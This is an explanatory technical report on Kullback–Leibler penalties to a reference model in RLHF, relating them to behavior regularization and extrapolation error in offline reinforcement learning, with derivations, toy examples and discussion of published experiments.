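# Kullback–Leibler Penalties to a Reference Model in Language Model Fine-Tuning as Behavior Regularization

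## What is the penalty to a reference model, and what does it do?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous corpus, then fine-tune it on much less data so that it behaves as they want. In one widely used form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The training objective usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the model that this training started from, called the reference model. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from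 Human Feedback*, describes this KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization in the field, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty in 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning", and again in 2019 for dialogue systems, as "KL-control". Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adopted it for OpenAI's early experiments with human judgments of text, and it has remained part of the method since. The usual argument for it comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed log of past actions and can badly misjudge actions missing from that log. Whether the argument applies to language models depends on what the penalty does to a model.

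### The policy and its reference

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible first token of the reply and draws one. It then does the same for the second token, with the first now part of the context, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the token probabilities:

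π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. The number of possible actions is then very large. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, write continuations of 24 tokens, so each prompt had roughly 10^113 possible responses. They collected about 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks.

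Fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes usable text, and developers keep a frozen copy of it for comparison, called the reference model, π_ref. In most recipes it is a supervised fine-tuned model, trained to imitate good responses that people wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a GPT-3-style model on Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had added. They used the resulting model both as the starting point of the policy and as the fixed reference.

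### The reward model and its errors

People are poor at giving consistent numerical scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, so RLHF asks them to choose between responses. Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

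P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns the score r. To train it, one shows it pairs on which people have already chosen, and adjusts its weights to reduce the average of

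−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the order is wrong. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Their reward model began as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that returns a single number, and it scores only the complete response.

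That score is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the quality that the developers really want, and each measurement of it takes a person's time. Researchers who study the gap between the two therefore use a model in place of the person. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxies on these labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then score any response with both models and compare the scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. However, a gold model of the same family as its proxies may share errors with them that human judges would not make.

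Overoptimization means that the gold reward stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human labelers. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different strength of the KL term, and asked the labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimization but got worse under heavy optimization, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

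Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without further training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n optimizes harder against the reward model, so best-of-n can also overoptimize. The method is simple, which makes it a convenient baseline for comparison with reinforcement learning.

### The objective

Without a KL term, training maximizes only the expected proxy reward. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that a perfect reward would not prevent it, because a policy that maximizes reward gains nothing from variety. In practice the collapse is partial and makes text repetitive and less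 fluent, as they show by citing earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code.

The KL term changes what counts as best. The usual objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

E_π is an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy in training, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference is penalized. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. At 1 nat, the policy's responses are about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, in the geometric mean; at 10 nats, they are about 22,000 times as likely. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao and colleagues use to compare sampling and training on the same scale. Taking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and taking the best of 60,000 gives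 about 10.

The penalty depends on the order of the two models inside the KL. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's responses. As Lambert notes, it is large when the new model puts substantial probability on something to which the reference gave little. It penalizes dropping responses less heavily. If a policy puts all its probability on one response that had probability 0.30 under the reference, its reverse KL is log(1/0.30), or 1.2 nats. Forward KL, which averages over the reference's responses, would be infinite for that policy because the policy gives zero probability to the other responses. Reverse KL is also convenient to compute, since training already samples from the current policy.

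Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the KL term splits into one term per token:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. An implementation lets the policy write a response, runs both models over it, and takes the log-probability that each assigned to each token. Subtracting and adding up gives an estimate of the KL from that one sample. Single terms can be negative, when the policy happens to draw a token that the reference favoured more than it did; only the average cannot fall below zero.

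Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, it accumulates with length. A policy that gives each of 100 tokens just 10% more probability than the reference does incurs a penalty of 9.5 nats. The penalty arises only where the two models disagree about the next token, given the text so far, so a response that opens unusually and then continues predictably is penalized for its opening and little else. Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment policy to a KL divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats a token, which means the policy gave its tokens about 1.5 times the probability the reference did, as a geometric mean.

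### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, and deriving it takes a few lines. For a single prompt, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The two terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

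J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the policy that maximizes J is π*. Lambert gives the derivation at length, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version and notes that the same argument underlies variational inference, a standard method of approximate statistics.

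The optimum is easier to read as a ratio between two responses a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Training multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their difference in reward. As β grows, the factor approaches 1 and the policy stays at the reference; as β shrinks towards 0, the policy concentrates on the top-scoring response. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without the scale of the reward. Some implementations write the objective in a form that makes this ratio less obvious. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − w and the KL by w, which is equivalent to β = w/(1 − w). Direct preference methods such as DPO start from the formula for π* and solve it for the reward, so the reference enters their loss as well.

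In practice, people use values of β so small that the optimum can lie very far from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on samples from the original model, then set β to 0.1 for summarizing news and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. By this formula, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^10, about 22,000, at the larger value and by about 3 × 10^14 at the smaller. Training may not reach the optimum, however. On a simpler task with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimum by sampling, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum after 2 million training episodes, which further training largely closed. How far a policy moves from the reference therefore depends on how long and how well it is trained, as well as on β.

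### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues noticed that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to give the updated belief. The reference model corresponds to the prior and exp(r/β) to the likelihood. They assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the optimal policy at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

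Suppose a reference model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and A has a 50% chance of being inoffensive while B is certain to be. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response gives 0.45 for A and 0.10 for B, which rescale to 82% and 18%. The policy shifts towards B as much as the evidence warrants, but still usually gives A. Maximizing reward alone would produce B every time.

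The analogy to Bayes' rule is looser for other values of β. Setting β to 0.1 raises the evidence to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had given the same verdict. A β above 1 gives the evidence less weight, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly describes a strong penalty as a modest update. There is no Bayesian reason to prefer one of these settings unless the reward is a log-probability, and scores from a Bradley–Terry model are not log-probabilities.

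From this reading, Korbak and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution do well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. One such method, generative distributional control, minimizes forward KL and obtains results comparable to those of KL-penalized training. They infer that RLHF works because it brings the model close to the target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

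The Bayesian view explains persuasively why penalized models stay fluent and varied, but it is much less helpful on reward errors. A Bayesian update treats its evidence as correct, so if the reward model gives nonsense a high score, the posterior contains more nonsense. Korbak and colleagues say that a reward model is only a proxy and that policies can exploit its mistakes, but in their scheme such mistakes make the target itself wrong, and accurate inference can't correct that. They also concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, including β. On their account, the KL term would belong in the objective even if the reward model were flawless, whereas the argument from offline reinforcement learning depends on the reward model being flawed, mainly on outputs far from the reference.

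### A price or a budget

A fixed β sets the strength of the penalty on drift, and the final distance from the reference follows from it. One can instead limit the distance directly by maximizing the expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε. The solution has the same form as before. If the limit binds, there is some β for which the penalized optimum has a KL divergence of exactly ε nats, and that optimum is also the best policy under the limit. The engineer now chooses ε, which determines β. If the limit applies to the average over prompts, as it usually does, a policy may stay close to the reference on most prompts and move far from it on a few.

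Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason to want a budget. Runs that differed only in their random seed, with the same β, sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. So they let β float. After each step they measured the current KL and computed its relative error against a target:

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2

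They then multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. This raised β when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Each step changed β by at most 2%, so doubling it took at least about 35 steps. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing, 8 for experiments with an artificial sentiment reward, and 10 for human judgments of sentiment.

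The same training loop often includes a separate KL term. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early RLHF work, implicitly penalizes each update for moving the policy away from a recent version of itself. This limits how fast the policy changes. Over many small steps the policy can still move any distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues note that the penalty makes that distance grow much more slowly. The penalty was still present when they set β to zero, as they did in most of their experiments.

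### A worked example: one overrated response

A toy example with four possible responses shows what the penalty does when the reward is wrong. The reference model gives the responses probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2, 0 and 10, and their gold rewards are 1, 2, 0 and −5. The proxy reward equals the gold reward for the three responses that the reference model commonly writes, but it is far too high for the rare fourth response. The table gives π* at three values of β.

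| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.195 |
| β = 5 | 0.570 | 0.348 | 0.077 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| β = 2 | 0.482 | 0.397 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| β = 1 | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.004 | 0.85 | 5.5 | 8.71 | −4.0 |

At β = 5 the policy is slightly better than the reference, because it has moved some probability from the first response to the second, which really is better. At β = 2 the proxy reward is higher still, but the gold reward has dropped below its starting point. At β = 1 the policy gives the terrible response 85% of the time. The table is a small example of overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls while the gold reward rises and then collapses.

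The fourth response scores 9 points higher than the first, but the first is 600 times as likely under the reference, and the logarithm of 600 is 6.4. By the ratio formula, the fourth becomes more likely than the first once 9/β exceeds 6.4, which happens when β falls below about 1.4. In general, a response that is k times rarer than another under the reference needs a score β log k points higher to become equally likely. A response a thousand times rarer needs 6.9β more points, and one a million times rarer needs only 13.8β. The penalty therefore discounts a rare response according to its log-probability, and would rule it out only if its reference probability were exactly zero. Language models give every string of tokens some probability, however small.

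A hard limit on the KL divergence does not solve the problem either. Always giving the second response would yield a gold reward of 2, the best possible, at a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the reference. Maximizing proxy reward under the same 1.2-nat limit, which corresponds to a β of 1.5, instead gives the fourth response a quarter of the probability and lowers the gold reward to −0.15. The limit does not distinguish between these two policies. Best-of-n has the same problem at large n. The best of 10 works very well here, with a gold reward of 1.90, because the fourth response appears among ten draws only 1% of the time. The gold reward falls to 1.33 for the best of 100 and −2.4 for the best of 1,000.

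Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a model to write fluent but bad text. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, while the KL term kept pulling the model towards natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Because the reward was entirely reversed, the accident doesn't show how often subtler errors do damage, but it does show that the KL term can preserve the form of good text without protecting its content.

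### Staying where the reward model was trained

The early papers give several reasons for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use it to discourage the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, since a KL penalty includes a bonus for spreading probability. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it for part of the task, because their labelers judged only style and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Neither reason depends on a flaw in the reward model.

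Another reason for the penalty is that the reward model may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty prevents the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues say that it keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the strongest claim, that staying near the starting model ensures that responses are in-distribution for the reward model, and so stops the policy from drifting into low-quality text or gibberish that scores highly.

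This claim holds only if the reward model's errors are concentrated on responses that the reference rarely produces, and are smaller than the penalty on those responses, which grows only with the logarithm of rarity. If a reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by more than about 14β points, a policy trained to the optimum will produce that response often.

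## What is extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning?

The expectation that a learned score will be too high on unfamiliar actions comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed logs. Hospitals and recommendation services hold such logs, and using a half-trained policy to collect more data would be costly or dangerous. Around 2018, researchers noticed that standard algorithms could fail badly on fixed logs, even those produced by a skilled policy. They traced the failure to the algorithms' estimates for actions missing from the logs.

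### Estimates built on estimates

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one. A robot that leans forward to gain speed may fall two steps later. The algorithm therefore learns a value, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, applied once per step, makes later rewards count for less.

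Each entry in the log holds a state s, the action a that somebody took, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. Q-learning, the standard method, adjusts a network until its values satisfy

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The reward r comes from the log, but the other term is the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so the algorithm is fitting one estimate to another. This is called bootstrapping, and each use of the formula is called a backup. Bootstrapping is useful because it lets an algorithm combine the good start of one recorded episode with the good ending of another.

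The problem is the maximum, which is taken over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. Training never compares the network's values for those actions with an outcome. When there are too many actions to enumerate, an actor-critic algorithm trains a separate policy network to find the action with the highest value, and that network finds actions with the same untested values.

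### Ten actions that nobody tried

Suppose six states follow one another and every reward is 0, so the true value of every action is 0. In each state, the log contains one action, which leads to the next state, and there are ten other actions that nobody tried. The network gives each untried action the same value as the recorded one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to underrate an action as to overrate it.

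Taking the maximum biases the estimates upward. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the best-looking action in the last state appears to be worth 1.54 on average. The backup assigns this value to the recorded action in the fifth state. The network then adds fresh noise around 1.54, and the maximum there averages 3.08. After five undiscounted backups, the recorded action in the first state has an estimated value of about 7.7.

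In this example, selection inflates the estimate by 1.54, and would do so even in a single-step problem. Bootstrapping then adds up the inflation over the steps. Discounting limits the total to 1.54/(1 − γ), but that is still 154 at the common setting of γ = 0.99.

An agent that could act would soon try the overrated action, receive 0, and lower its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that overestimation can even help such an agent, because it leads the agent to explore what it knows least about. But an agent learning from a fixed log never collects the observation that would correct the error.

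Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the same argument as an inequality. The total error in a value after k rounds of training is at most the new error from round k plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state from round k − 1. They expect the new error to be high on actions missing from the data, because training never directly reduces it there. More data of the same kind may not help. When they trained a standard algorithm on increasingly large sets of expert data for a simulated running robot, the policy's estimated values were very large but its actual returns were negative, and the larger datasets did not close the gap.

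### The experiments that named the error

Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem extrapolation error and listed three related causes. The log may contain nothing close to the action being evaluated. It may contain too few samples to estimate how likely each random outcome is. Even with enough data, training weights errors by how often each action appears in the log, so the fit can be poor on actions that the new policy favors.

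They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. In one test, the log held a million training steps from a DDPG agent with heavy random noise added to its actions, which produced a wide variety of states and actions. In another, it held a million steps from a trained expert. In a third, two agents learned at the same time from the same growing log, but only one of them chose the actions.

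In all three tests, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The third test is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data. The only differences were that they started from different networks and that only the data-gathering agent tried out its own choices. On the expert log, the offline agent quickly learned to take actions that the expert never took, because it estimated their values to be high.

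Their remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns to imitate the actions in the log and proposes n candidates in each state. A second network may adjust each candidate within a small limit, and the algorithm takes the one with the highest value. Without the adjustment, this is best-of-n sampling applied to single actions, and with n = 1 it is imitation. As n and the permitted adjustment grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ matched or beat the policy behind the data in every test. It also learned well from 100,000 steps by an expert who acted at random 30% of the time, while imitation copied the mistakes. They also prove that when outcomes are deterministic and there are finitely many states, extrapolation error is zero for every reward function only if the policy never takes an unrecorded action.

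### Near the data, or only within it

BCQ keeps the policy close to the behavior policy μ by construction. The more common approach charges for distance, and Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected its variants in one framework, BRAC. In this report's notation, the policy maximizes

E_π[Q(s, a)] − β · D(π, μ)

in each state, where D can be the KL divergence or another measure of distance between distributions. One can also subtract the penalty inside the backup, so that an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy will later stray from the data. Wu and colleagues found this slightly better in most cases.

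Kumar and colleagues objected that such a density penalty is too restrictive. They proposed a support constraint instead, which forbids the policy from taking actions whose probability under μ is below a small threshold but lets it divide its probability among the remaining actions in any way.

The disagreement is easiest to see when the behavior policy is spread out. Suppose μ chooses evenly among 1,000 actions, only one of them good. Under a KL penalty, the policy takes the good action half the time only once its estimated lead reaches 6.9β points, while a support constraint lets the policy always take it. If the log has a million records for this state, each action has about a thousand trials, so the estimates are reliable and the KL penalty gives up reward without any benefit. If the log has only 2,000 records, each action has about two trials. Even if all the actions were equally good,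 the highest of the 1,000 two-trial averages would be about 2.3 single-trial standard deviations too high, and the support constraint would allow the policy to always choose that action. The KL penalty protects against this without using the number of records.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues tested their algorithm, BEAR, on data from random, half-trained and optimal policies, and it did well on all three. BCQ mostly copied the data, which worked for optimal data and failed for random data. Ordinary reinforcement learning often did well on random data, where every action is familiar, which is good evidence that unfamiliar actions cause its failures on other data. Replacing BEAR's constraint with a KL penalty gave similar results on optimal data but worse results on half-trained data, even after tuning.

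Wu and colleagues (Tucker co-wrote both papers) ran similar tasks and found no such difference. When they tuned learning rates and penalty strengths separately for each measure of distance, KL, BEAR's measure and a third measure all performed alike. KL looked worse when they reused the settings tuned for BEAR's measure, which they give as an example of a false conclusion. They also found that BEAR's policy almost never satisfied its constraint at the recommended threshold. The multiplier enforcing the constraint kept rising, so in practice BEAR worked as a strong penalty. I would therefore not count BEAR's results as much evidence for support constraints themselves. A weakness of the tuning is that Wu and colleagues picked the best settings by testing in the real environment, which an engineer with only a log can't do.

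Better evidence for support constraints comes from datasets in which actions vary widely in some states and little in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad. A single β is either too strong for the highway or too weak for the red light. In a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms, two density-constrained methods got stuck in the rooms, and loosening the constraint made them hit the walls in the hallways. A method that approximates a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time.

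On larger mazes with uneven data, the new method scored 73 and 53, compared with 55 and 42 for the density-based method it builds on. On two less uneven datasets, the methods scored nearly the same in one, and the density method led 50 to 45 in the other. BEAR scored 0 on both large mazes. Singh and colleagues found that support constraints made little difference on standard benchmark data, which vary less from state to state, and they suggest that this evenness explains why density penalties have done so well there. Wu and colleagues expected the distinction between support constraints and density penalties to matter more in contextual bandits, where each situation calls for one action and there are no later steps. For language models, where every string has some probability, a support constraint would need a threshold.

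### Coverage and pessimism

Both remedies depend on how well the log represents the actions that the new policy would take. A standard measure of this coverage is the coefficient

C = E_π[π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of how many times likelier the new policy is to take them than the behavior policy was. C equals 1 when the policies are the same and is infinite if π ever takes an action that μ never takes. As a rough rule, n records from μ say as much about the average reward of π as n/C records from π itself would. Many theoretical papers use the largest ratio in place of the average, and in problems with several steps the ratio must also cover the states that each policy visits.

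C relates to the KL divergence by a simple inequality. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so C is at least e^KL. It can be far larger. Take the toy example from the previous section, with four responses and a badly overrated fourth, and suppose that the reference model also produced the records. Always giving the second response, the best policy available, has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats and a C of 3.3. The penalized policy at β = 2, which gives the terrible response 7% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 0.28 nats but a C of 6.2. Ranked by KL, the bad policy looks closer to the data. Ranked by coverage, it looks worse, because squaring the probability of a rare response before dividing by μ makes that response dominate the sum. (C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, which can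 itself serve as a penalty.)

A pessimistic learner adjusts its value estimates without directly constraining the policy. It scores each action by a low value that is still consistent with the data, often the average reward minus a margin that shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and one action has averaged 1.0 over 1,000 trials while another has averaged 1.3 over 4. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.94 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, so the learner chooses the first. An untried action gets the lowest plausible score.

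Lowering value estimates and penalizing poor coverage overlap in practice. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, lowers each value by β(π/μ − 1) in the simplest case, according to Singh and colleagues. That deduction averages β(C − 1) over the policy's own actions, so it has the same effect on the objective as a penalty for poor coverage.

*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) lists a third option besides pessimism and policy constraints, which is to avoid taking the maximum over actions when learning values. This approach estimates the value of the policy that produced the log and improves on that policy only once. That one improvement can still favor an overrated action, but the error no longer compounds. The paper describes this approach as more stable, while pessimism comes with performance guarantees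 and policy constraints may make better use of what neural networks can represent.

### Chatbots trained on recorded conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) directly connected the KL penalty on language models with the study of extrapolation error. They let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. They then trained new models on this log without collecting further conversations.

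The reward was computed from the conversations themselves. It combined signs of positive sentiment, conversation length, the number of words users typed, laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), how close the reply was in meaning to the message, and whether the model asked questions. Each word in the 20,000-word vocabulary was an action. The largest of 20,000 independent noise draws averages about 4.0, compared with 1.54 for ten, though real errors on similar words are correlated, which would lower the figure. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, so compounding could at most double the inflation from a single step. In their setting, the size of the vocabulary probably did more harm than the number of steps.

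They pre-trained a language model p on film and Reddit dialogue and maximized

E_π[r(τ)] / c − KL(π ‖ p)

where τ is a sequence of words and c, which they set to 2, plays the part of β. This is the objective of the previous section with the whole expression divided by β.

The penalty also changes the backup. With a KL penalty, the best achievable value of a state is β log Z, as in the derivation of the optimal policy, so the backup can use

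β log Σ_a′ p(a′ | s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′) / β)

in place of the plain maximum. Jaques and colleagues call their version Ψ-learning. It counts each word in proportion to its probability under the pre-trained model, so noise on implausible words barely registers. In the example with ten untried actions, suppose p gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.001. With β = 1, the inflation per step falls from 1.54 to less than 0.01. A large error still gets through. If the network overrates one of those ten actions by 10 points, the value of the state rises by about 3.1.

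For comparison, they trained models with ordinary Q-learning, with a variant that uses pessimistic estimates (the lowest of several randomly perturbed outputs of the network), and with a version of BCQ for discrete actions, which samples words from p and keeps the one with the highest value. Ninety crowd workers chatted with the models for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings on five seven-point scales. The table shows three of the scales and the total of all five, which has a maximum of 35.

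| Method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete BCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.6 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 10.9 |
| Q-learning, pessimistic estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.1 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 14.0 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.7 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning, averaged prior | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 14.4 |

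Jaques and colleagues report a total of 11.91 for Q-learning, but its five scores add up to 10.9. As a group, the models with a KL penalty scored significantly higher than those without. Averaging the priors of several models that had produced the log should bring the reference closer to the true behavior policy, but it made no clear difference.

These results support the penalty, but they support the extrapolation account less than they seem to. The Q-learning model asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-word limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Its incoherence may well come from inflated values on unfamiliar word sequences. But the constant questions would occur even with perfect value estimates, because the model was rewarded for asking them. Jaques and colleagues also say in a footnote that their penalized models drew more of the rewarded reactions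 from users than the pre-trained model did, but earned no better quality ratings. So the penalty kept offline training from ruining the model, but the experiment gives no sign that people liked the result more than the pre-trained model.

Jaques and colleagues attribute BCQ's poor results in dialogue to its underlying Q-network, which has no penalty and drifts until its values for ordinary language are meaningless. Using those values to choose among sensible words then gives near-random text. They also had to drop BCQ's nudging network, which may have contributed. Later that year, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that a different discrete version of BCQ beat all the earlier algorithms it was tested against on Atari games, where the player has at most 18 actions. BCQ's weakness in dialogue is therefore probably due more to Jaques and colleagues' adaptation,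 or to large vocabularies, than to staying within the data.

### When the behavior policy is an estimate

Penalizing distance from the behavior policy μ requires the probabilities that μ gives to actions, but a log records only the actions. Most methods therefore fit a network to the log and penalize distance from that network instead. BRAC does this in its basic KL form.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows how a policy fitted to logged data can go wrong. For robots, the fitted policy usually gives a mean action and a variance in each state. The variance should grow in states far from the logged data, where the network has no basis for predicting an action, but the paper found that it shrinks almost to zero. Training rewards the network for matching the recorded actions and doesn't reward high variance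 elsewhere.

For a single action dimension, the KL divergence between the learned policy, with mean m and standard deviation s, and the fitted one, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, is

log(s₀/s) + [s² + (m − m₀)²] / (2s₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the policy's mean differs from the fitted mean by 0.5 and the policy's standard deviation s is 0.1. If the fitted standard deviation s₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If s₀ is 0.01, it is about 1,300. The gradient that pushes the policy towards the fitted mean grows as 1/s₀², so it is 100 times larger in the second case. The penalty is then strongest in unfamiliar states, where it pulls the policy towards a mean that is poor because no data informed it.

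To check that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean at one that achieved 60% of the best performance and varied only its variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients exploded and returns fell or collapsed. They then replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task where a simulated hand must open a door, they kept the mean fixed and changed only the source of the variance. Success rates were near 100% with the Gaussian process, while the usual neural estimates of uncertainty reached at most 20% before getting worse. The neural references already had a minimum variance, which did not solve the problem.

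Their agents learned online with expert demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how much damage the same flaw does in purely offline training, where the agent never reaches the unfamiliar states. Jaques and colleagues had reduced the risk differently, by using a reference model pre-trained on other dialogue, which they reasoned would estimate word probabilities more reliably than a model fitted to a small log.

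## How closely does human-feedback training match the offline problem?

Jaques and colleagues trained their dialogue models on a fixed log, so their problem was strictly offline. In most human-feedback training since then, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and a reward model scores them. Only the human judgments used to train the reward model stay fixed.

The comparison also depends on what counts as an action. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, each token leads to exactly one next state, and the reward comes with the last token. Without a discount, this gives the same objective as treating the whole response as a single action.

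| | Offline reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| State | A situation in the log, such as a robot's position and speed | The prompt, or the prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | A movement or a choice | The whole response, or the next token |
| Recorded data | States, actions, rewards and next states | Prompts, pairs of responses, and a choice within each pair |
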